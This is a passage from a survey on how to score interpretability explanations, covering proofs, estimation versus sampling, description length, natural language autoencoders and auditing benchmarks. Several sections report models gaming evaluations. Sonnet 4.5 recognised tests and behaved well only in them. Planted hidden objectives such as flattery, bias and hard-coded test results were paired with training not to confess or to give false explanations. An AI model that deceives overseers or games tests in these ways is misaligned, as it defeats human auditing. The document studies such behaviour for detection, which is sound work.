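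In the real networks, approximating each matrix separately gave a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but a short proof has to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the difficulty will grow with the number of layers.

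Compact proofs would make an excellent filter for explanations, since they can be checked automatically and are very hard to game. They can't always rank explanations, though. One proof clearly beats another if it is both shorter and gives a tighter bound, but otherwise someone has to decide how many operations a percentage point of accuracy is worth. The method also takes too much computation for now. The transformers tested had one layer and no MLP blocks, and the team could run the brute-force proof only on inputs of up to four numbers.

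Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, which suggests that searching for short proofs would also lead to understanding. But people wrote all 102 proof strategies, starting from an explanation they already had. An automated search might find short proofs that nobody can follow. Gross and colleagues also say that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

### Competing with random sampling

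One way to avoid the worst case is to estimate how a network typically behaves instead of proving a bound. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund the work on proofs, has made this its main goal. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC considers an explanation good if it lets an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

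Let M(x) be the network's output on input x, and μ its average over all inputs. Averaging the outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. An estimate G based on an explanation therefore has to satisfy

(G − μ)² ≤ Var(M)/N,

using about as much computing as N runs of the network. Suppose M(x) is 1 when a network answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and the network is right 98% of the time. The variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. With the computing needed for 100 runs, the estimate has to be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

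For example, if a single neuron applies ReLU to an input that follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without any sampling, whereas an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.058.

Knowing a network's structure helps most with estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million samples and multiply the results.

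The simple version of this test has an obvious loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center closes it by adding a question, c, that changes each time:

average over c of (G(c) − μ(c))² ≤ average over c of Var(M given c)/N.

The explanation also can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters, so it is too short to include an answer to every question.

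The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it is derived from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. Without this condition, random sampling would pass the test. ARC has no formal definition of the term, though its researchers say their opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide their work. A program can check the estimate's error and how much computation it used, but a person still has to judge whether the method is mechanistic.

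#### Results on random networks

By the end of 2025, ARC had an algorithm that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, and it had promising results on networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) completed the work on random networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks averages, correlations between pairs of neurons and, in the more detailed versions, relationships among three or four neurons.

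On networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, while that many samples would usually contain no such event.

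Wu and colleagues also tried spreading the samples more evenly over the possible inputs, which requires no knowledge of the network. This alone improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of up to about 10, so a small improvement over sampling wouldn't show that an algorithm had used any knowledge of the network.

The target seems to have led to discoveries. The basic method dates from 2022, but Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the decision to compete with sampling for several new details that made the method accurate enough. Wu and colleagues confirmed that two of these details were necessary, since without them the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. In this case, people did the searching, and they found a better estimation algorithm.

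ARC has since opened the problem to everyone through a contest. Entrants receive the weights of a random network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average activity of every hidden neuron. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* allows sampling, analysis of the weights, mixtures of the two and help from language models, so methods no longer have to be mechanistic. The score is nearly a crisp verifier, though the organisers were still adjusting it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, they would re-score earlier entries after any major change to how they measure computing.

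#### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Random networks contain no learned features or circuits, and Wu and colleagues have no good guarantees for trained ones. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, shows how hard even small trained networks can be to analyze. One family of these models takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

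The smallest model ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. It gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 attempts. Its answer depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where the multipliers a₀ and a₁ change from one region of inputs to another. In two of the regions the multipliers need to be equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. From this, the researchers calculated an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

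They also roughly matched sampling on a model with 32 parameters, but not on one with 432. The larger model has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one. Another compares the latest number with the largest of the others, ignoring one earlier position. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained model.

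These look like good units, since people can understand them and have used them to design a more accurate network. But most of the other neurons have too many connections to explain this way, and the researchers did not account for the errors in their approximations. So they could not turn what they knew into an estimate that competed with sampling. An automated search could have the same problem, because finding a useful unit may not improve the score until the search has explained much of the rest of the network.

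An explanation might also score well even if no person could understand it. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as big and incomprehensible as the network itself, and usable only by an algorithm. Its researchers describe their approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Counting bits

Description length gives a reason to prefer simple explanations. In its standard form, the two-part code, a sender wants to transmit some data D to a receiver and can first send a hypothesis H that makes the data easier to describe. The total cost is

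L(H) + L(D | H),

where the first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and the second is the number needed to state the data once the receiver knows it. A simplistic hypothesis leaves too much data to send, and one that memorises the data costs too much to state.

For an SAE, the hypothesis is the dictionary. For each activation, the sender then transmits which latents are active, how strongly, and any correction for the remaining error. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this idea to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. The SAEs that scored best had latents for substantial line segments, while those that memorised whole digits or split them into tiny fragments did worse. A person might make the same choice, although the images were much simpler than a language model's activations.

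The result can depend on the code. Suppose two dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well. One has 1,000 latents, with 10 active at a time, and the other has a million, with 6 active at a time. The sender could name the active latents in order, which takes about 10 bits per latent in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one. The sender could save bits by leaving out the order, which the receiver doesn't need. The strength of each active latent also takes some bits.

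| Code | Small dictionary, bits per activation | Large dictionary, bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered names, 4 bits per strength | 139.7 | 143.6 |
| Ordered names, 8 bits per strength | 179.7 | 167.6 |
| Unordered names, 8 bits per strength | 157.8 | 158.1 |

The small dictionary does better in the first and third rows, and the large one in the second. The amount of data also matters, because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. If each latent's direction is a list of 768 numbers at 16 bits each, the large dictionary takes about 12 billion more bits to send. In the second row it saves about 12 bits per activation, so it would save bits overall only with more than about a billion activations.

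Some of these choices are easier to settle than others. A sender who wants the shortest message shouldn't transmit an ordering that the receiver doesn't need. But the precision of the strengths depends on how much error is acceptable, which has no correct value until researchers decide which errors matter. The code also has to reflect what the receiver already knows, and that knowledge produced the tie in the earlier example with colours and shapes.

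To compare SAEs with weight components, researchers must also choose whether to transmit activations or weights. They could instead use each method to help transmit the network's outputs, but an SAE for one layer would then need a description of how the other layers use its latents.

ARC's researchers avoid part of this problem with a related measure, "surprise accounting", which counts the bits in an explanation of why a model performs well. For the 10-parameter model, they counted 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 for which multiplier was larger in four regions, and 22 for the two close matches. (Each match is to one part in 2,048, which is 2¹¹, so it counts for 11 bits.) They consider a model fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that went into training it. Nobody knows that number exactly, so they say only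 that 40 bits is plausibly low enough.

Once researchers have fixed the code, scoring by description length is automatic, repeatable and finely graded. It also takes little enough compute to use for SAEs on large models, since it mainly requires running the SAE and counting. However, compression doesn't guarantee understanding. The individual bits of a compressed computer file, for example, mean nothing to a reader. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires that people be able to understand each latent separately. Code length alone can't establish whether an SAE meets this condition.

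### Rebuilding an activation from text

A more direct way to get a readable explanation is to require that it be in English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does this with two language models that are trained together. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

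*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the score for an activation z and its reconstruction ẑ as

r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ)),

after rescaling both to the same length. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the score is −0.2.

Unlike compact proofs and mechanistic estimation, this method already works on large language models. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved during training. The descriptions can mention any concept, so a verbalizer could describe a pattern no one had thought to look for. The method takes a fair amount of compute, though, because scoring each activation requires one language model to write a passage and another to read it.

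The descriptions' readability doesn't come entirely from the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the model under study. Developers therefore first train them on examples that pair an activation with a summary, written by Anthropic's Claude, of the preceding text. The models learn to use ordinary English from these examples. A private code that only the reconstructor understood would score just as well on reconstruction. Similarly, the jointly trained teacher and student in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* settled on examples that people could not interpret.

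The verbalizer can also raise its score by quoting the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions and rebuilds the last one. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. To measure how much quoting could help, the researchers trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of text. It accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations, while the full system accounted for about 80%.

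A system could therefore get most of the score by copying the text and explaining nothing. The researchers did not consider this a major problem for now, because the version that quoted more did at least as well on most of their other tests. But a search that maximised reconstruction alone would strongly reward quoting.

A false statement may also survive if the rest of the description is good enough. Even identifying false statements is hard. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is implausible, but researchers can't rule out that the model was representing something about dogs, so the paper avoids calling it false.

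The score is automatic and graded, but it falls well short of a crisp verifier. The reconstructor is a trained model, so the same description can score differently as the reconstructor learns. Freezing it would give every candidate the same test, but would favour descriptions in the style it was trained on. A researcher could also reword each description and score it again. This would expose private codes and verbatim quotation, but not a plausible summary that has little to do with the model's computation.

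### Programs that predict human and animal choices

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem in explaining how people and animals make decisions. They can observe the choices but have no agreed list of the mental quantities behind them. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch to find short programs that explain such choices. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), the search favours programs that give the observed behaviour the highest likelihood.

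For a series of choices, the score is

log p(choice 1) + log p(choice 2) + …,

where p is the probability that the program gave to the choice that the person or animal actually made. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two levers. A program that guesses gives each choice a probability of 0.5, while a better one might give 0.8 to every choice the person makes. Over 100 choices, the scores with logarithms to base 2 are −100 and −32. These are also description lengths with the sign reversed, because a receiver with the better program would need only 32 bits to learn what the person chose.

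The programs can define their own internal quantities. One might keep a running value V for each lever and update it to V + α(reward − V), where α controls how quickly the person learns. Another might track something no psychologist has named. Because α differs between people, the search has to fit it to the data before scoring a program. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) notes that the original FunSearch did not support such fitted parameters, and adds them along with a likelihood score, citing Castro and colleagues as the inspiration.

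This score has most of the properties that made FunSearch work. It is automatic, repeatable and finely graded, and it takes little compute when the programs are small. Testing programs on choices that the search never used can filter out those that merely memorise the old ones. However, a model can have a high likelihood without being readable. Neural networks also predict behaviour well, but researchers want programs because people can read them. That readability comes from restricting the search to programs, and even a program can be long and obscure. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* adds further checks that human modellers usually perform, which suggests that it does not treat predictive accuracy as sufficient.

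An agent could apply the same method to a neural network by looking for a program that predicts its outputs. For the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the program "return the largest number" would predict the output correctly about 99.92% of the time. It is short and readable, but it doesn't describe attention and would fit any other network that had learned the task. To reward an account of how these particular networks work, the score would also have to test predictions about the effects of changing their weights or activations. Researchers would have to choose which changes to test, and testing only changes to neurons would favor a program written in terms of neurons.

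## Scoring by usefulness on a separate task

Another proposal is to score what people or agents can do with explanations, rather than the explanations themselves. Researchers choose a task with its own measure of success, such as finding a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model, and check whether a unit helps. The unit can be a direction, a matrix or a kind of unit that nobody has named yet, whereas SynthSAEBench accepts only directions and so could not score a weight component.

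### The pragmatic case

The main statement of this position is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from a few readable latents would generalize better to unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false.

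The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal researchers can't yet study directly. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's checks on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts behaviour, to make the model less aware of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although researchers had put great effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

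Better reconstruction scores would never have revealed this. Google DeepMind therefore wants researchers to judge even attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their results on tasks. A task can also test understanding directly, by checking a prediction. For example, Gao and colleagues used the sparse bracket circuit to correctly predict that long lists would cause errors.

The team still values SAEs for finding things nobody was looking for. In one project, researchers came across latents that seemed to track whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. They then devised a test and found that changing these latents made the model invent answers or claim ignorance. The team notes that there are many ways to cheat on such a test, such as searching for a vector that changes how often the model outputs "I don't know". They found the result interesting because the search that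 produced the latents did not refer to refusing to answer. A search that maximised the test score would not have given them that reassurance.

### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. He wants to fully understand how neural networks work, and gives two reasons.

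The first reason is that some explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, which may mislead, whereas a proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones. If researchers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, so a steering vector that passes today's test might later fail without warning.

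Gao agrees that research needs measurement, but he would measure understanding directly. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time.

Scoring on practical tasks could easily miss progress of this kind. Sparse training takes too much compute to use on the largest models, so it would be of little use for auditing them. Gao argues that it could still lead to that in steps, because a fully understood GPT-1, the small first model in OpenAI's GPT series, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. But the units in that GPT-1 might score nothing on a current task.

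One commenter on Gao's post thinks the goal is unattainable because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and because answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. By contrast, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that when a field scores both understanding and results, the score for results crowds out the score for understanding. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team thinks researchers already do more of it than its value justifies.

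The two sides are closest in the approach of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide along the way. In one of Lindsey's projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. They first found a direction that seemed to represent it, and only then asked whether that direction could make the model harder to manipulate. A search guided by that task from the start might never have found the direction.

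### Detecting a property

SAEBench's probing scores compare one SAE with another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs detect properties better than methods that don't use them. The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the activations directly. The SAE classifiers used only the latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them.

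The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. To measure what SAE classifiers added, they ran a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows" with and without those classifiers among the options. In this procedure, a researcher trains every available method, picks the one with the best AUC on validation data, and reports its AUC on separate test data.

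An extra option can make the result worse. Suppose the best standard classifier has an AUC of 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE classifier has 0.91 and 0.87. A researcher who chooses by validation AUC will pick the SAE classifier, and the test AUC will fall from 0.89 to 0.87.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result fell slightly. The team found no meaningful improvement from SAEs when there were very few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when up to half the training labels were flipped, although they had expected SAEs to help more in these difficult conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

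Readable latents helped explain some failures. A classifier for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant of its eight latents raised its AUC by 0.024 on text in a different language. But Kantamneni and colleagues report that simple methods without SAEs could find misleading patterns and faulty data about as well as SAEs could.

### Steering a model

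Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models, from existing descriptions of SAE latents. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

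score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the question scores zero.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (training the model further). SAEs were not competitive. They were also worse at detecting concepts than difference-in-means, a much simpler method that subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it.

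In the later study *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) show how much such a result depends on the way researchers use the unit. They replaced the automatic descriptions with labels based on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts by topic. They matched latents with tags by how often each latent was active in posts with that tag, kept the 50 best pairs that passed their filters for each site, and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. On several sites, SAE steering scored about as well as finetuning did in AxBench, though still below prompting. A test of 100 random latents with the original descriptions gave scores close to the poor ones in AxBench.

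The comparison with finetuning is uneven, because prompting also scored better on the new labels, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than the original descriptions, and finetuning might have improved too. Keeping the 50 best pairs also limits the test to concepts that the SAE represents well. Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen greatly raised the scores without inventing a new unit or training a new SAE. A search that judged SAEs by the original scores would have penalized the latents for faults that lay partly in their descriptions.

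AxBench and the probing study also chose the property in advance and gave the competing methods labelled examples of it. This favours methods that learn one direction for one purpose. SAEs learn their latents without labels, an advantage that matters most when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

### Finding a hidden objective

An auditing game comes closer to that situation. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other researchers try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward.

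Crediting that success to a unit of analysis requires knowing how each team found the answer. Google DeepMind's team admires the game but notes that the players had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" for those documents. People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt.

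Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by having an agent play it. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents describing it. The team then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

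In each test, the agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
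| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue plain text outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. None of these methods uses the network's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target model.

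They did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs, after seeing latents related to AI governance and criticism of government. But prefilling with a helper model and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14.

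Useful latents didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE tool showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It also affects tools unrelated to interpretability, since the agent never used the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

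The best tools may have succeeded partly because of how the team planted the behaviours. With a helper model, text completion found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because the models reproduced text similar to those documents. The hardest group of models was trained on conversations and then trained not to confess, using the stronger method. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A search for better auditing tools could therefore raise its average score by finding tools that are better at recovering training documents, but such documents may not exist for an objective that a model acquires by accident.

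### Assigning credit to the unit

The outcome of an audit can be nearly crisp, because the benchmark's authors know which behaviour they planted. It is harder to say what caused it. An agent might succeed because a latent pointed to the answer, because its instructions suggested good questions, or because the target model gives itself away to anyone who talks to it. To assign credit to a unit, researchers have to estimate

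credit = P(success with the unit) − P(success without it),

with the same agent, target models, instructions and budget on both sides. What "without it" means depends on which other explanation they want to rule out.

| Comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same agent with chat alone | Plain questioning was enough |
| The same agent with the best tools that don't use the unit | A simpler method gives the same gain |
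| The same tool showing neurons, or latents with shuffled descriptions | The gain came from the tool's design or from hints in its output |

AuditBench makes the first two comparisons, and the quiver of arrows makes the second. Pando, another interpretability benchmark, controls for plain questioning. The third comparison resembles the control in the teachability test for AlphaZero's concepts, where a second student studied random positions.

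Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs with chat alone, in 55% with a tool that lists active SAE latents, and in 52% when the same tool lists neurons instead. The tool adds 15 percentage points, but the choice of latents over neurons accounts for only 3 of them. To measure that 3-point difference with a standard error of 1.5 points, a researcher would need about 2,200 independent runs with each version of the tool. At AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens per run, the agent would write about 110 million tokens in total to test one kind of unit. FunSearch could score a million programs because each check took so little computing, whereas an audit is better suited to filtering a few final candidates.

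Credit also depends on the other tools available. On the model that was sceptical about regulation, adding SAEs to chat alone produced seven more successes. With prefilling, the agent already succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so SAEs could add at most one. Similarly, either hidden unit in the XOR network could be removed without loss as long as the other remained. A practitioner may reasonably ignore a unit that duplicates a simpler tool. But when the comparison is used as a verifier, its baseline is not fixed in advance, because the same unit would have received more credit before anyone thought of prefilling.

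A new kind of unit would also start at a disadvantage because it would lack the public descriptions and software that SAE latents already have. Its first score might mostly reflect a clumsy tool. Text completion's score, for example, rose from about 35% to 58% when a helper model operated it, although the underlying technique was the same. Researchers could develop every candidate equally, but that would multiply the work. Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run full audits for every design decision, so they tuned their tools with a quicker test of whether the output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent find the behaviour.

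## What happened when agents searched against interpretability scores

Agents have searched against several of the substitute evaluators described above, and most of the scores went up. Whether a search could have produced a new unit of analysis depends on what the agent was free to change. A higher score is weaker evidence of a better explanation when the agent tried many candidates and the score was noisy.

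### Searches with a fixed unit

The agents in *SAEScientist-Bench* had the least freedom. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and an already trained SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. It had to choose which of the SAE's 131,072 latents best represented the concept. It could write test sentences and see which latents they activated, but it never saw the texts used to score its choice. Ten agents each attempted 20 of these tasks, three times per task.

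The overall score is the average of three measures:

- Rank compares the latent's activity with that of every other latent in the dictionary. A score of 100 means that it ranks as high as a reference latent chosen by experts.
- Activation measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from texts that don't.
- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when a program amplifies the latent, compared with no steering or with a random direction.

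The best agent, built on Kimi K3, averaged 65.8 overall, while the experts' latents averaged 85.6. Agents came close to the experts on activation, where the best score was 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. The gap was wider on steering, where the best agent scored 31.5 against the experts' 57.8.

The agents couldn't see their scores, so they had no way to exploit them. Many of their failures came from misreading their own experiments. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose a latent for Portuguese that was less active on the agent's Portuguese test sentence (3.81) than on the English translation (4.50). It read its results better on another task, where it rejected a promising latent for cats after noticing that the latent was even more active on the phrase "Copycat killer".

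Even with hidden tests, the overall score depends on a judgement about what matters. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' latent (88.8 against 85.0). But the average position of Sol's latent in the dictionary was about 49 times further down, so its rank score was only 4.0 and its overall score was 64.2, compared with 95.0 for the experts' latent. Someone who only wanted the model to answer in Portuguese would have had little reason to prefer the experts' latent.

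In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, more freedom by letting it redesign the SAE. He asked it to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench-16k, the benchmark with 16,384 planted features. Claude worked in a loop, each time picking an idea, testing it and writing a report. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the classifiers trained with the correct labels. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A decoder that Chanin trained on the features' true activity reached about 0.87, so an SAE of that size had little room left to improve.

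The change that impressed him most came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning that he had never heard of. An ordinary SAE encodes an activation once. Claude's version also encodes the error left by its first reconstruction and uses 30% of the result to correct the latents. Further corrections made the reconstruction more accurate, but the latents then matched the planted features less well. A search scored on reconstruction would have kept those extra corrections, so comparing the latents with the planted features prevented a mistake.

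Claude found this idea and one other on its own. The rest of the improvements came from options already in Chanin's code or from his suggestions. Bart Bussmann, commenting on the post, reported that his agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same task. They added a step that checks each active latent and switches it off if the reconstruction doesn't need it.

It isn't clear that any of this helps with real language models. The 30% correction seemed to break SAEs trained on them, and the effects of smaller corrections were hard to distinguish from noise. Chanin estimates that testing one design change properly on SAEBench can easily cost over $1,000. He also suspects that Claude adapted its design too closely to one artificial dataset.

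The unit couldn't change in this search either, because the benchmark can score only latents.

### Searches with an open unit

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours instead of units. They trained 720 copies of the small language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as buying a car only if it does at most 32 miles per gallon. Each rule used one to four of ten named fields, like price and colour. An agent saw a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict that model's answers to another 90.

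The benchmark also controls for simply asking the models about their rules. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain themselves. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information for the agent | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
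|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Vote by decision trees (no agent) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its replies were true. When they were not, the most useful tools were gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's answer is to each field, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. Both improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit.

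SAE latents seemed to show what an input was about, but not which parts of it affected the decision. Latents for car brands were active whether or not the rule used the brand. Zhong and colleagues counted how often the descriptions of active latents mentioned each field, but these counts identified the fields in the rule no better than chance. The test may underestimate how informative the latents themselves are, because it depends on their descriptions and because the SAEs were trained before the models were trained on the rules.

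Zhong and colleagues then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the agent that reads the tools' output. Over 25.5 hours, and at a cost of about $600, Claude Code tried 78 versions, developing them on car-buying models that had no training in explanation. Accuracy on these models rose from 80.7% with relevance patching, the best single method, to 82.7% with the final version. The 90% confidence intervals extend more than three points on each side, so the improvement could be noise. There is stronger evidence that the agent got better at naming the fields in the rule, where its F1 rose from 80.1% to 85.0%. Both measures also improved, by smaller amounts, on other kinds of decision and on models with false explanations.

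The main score measured only predictions, so any unit that made them more accurate would have raised it. Claude Code tried SAE latents, attention weights, the model's hidden activations and classifiers trained on those activations, but all of them made the results worse. It discarded more than 45 versions and found no new source of information. It kept relevance patching, a program that lists simple rules consistent with the ten answers, clearer instructions and shorter summaries.

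People gave Claude Code only encouragement and one technical suggestion, which did not help and was about a method it had already considered. When they told it to try more radical approaches, it came up with the program that lists rules, the first version to beat relevance patching. When they later asked for "ground-breaking ideas", it spent four and a half hours on the latents, activations and classifiers that didn't work.

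This is the most direct evidence for step 3 of the argument, that automated agents will refine existing units rather than invent better ones. The evidence is weak because it comes from one run on a task that hardly needed a new unit. Every rule used fields already named in the input, so existing vocabulary was enough to state the correct explanation. A better test would plant a behaviour that depends on a quantity not named in the input.

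In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) also left the form of the explanation open, but their agents explained tables of data rather than the inside of a network. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeatedly rewrote a Python program that learns to predict one column of a table from the others and prints a description of what it has learned.

One score was the program's accuracy across 65 datasets. The other, for interpretability, was the share of 43 questions that a language model, GPT-4o, could answer from the printed description alone. For example, the description might be

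y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

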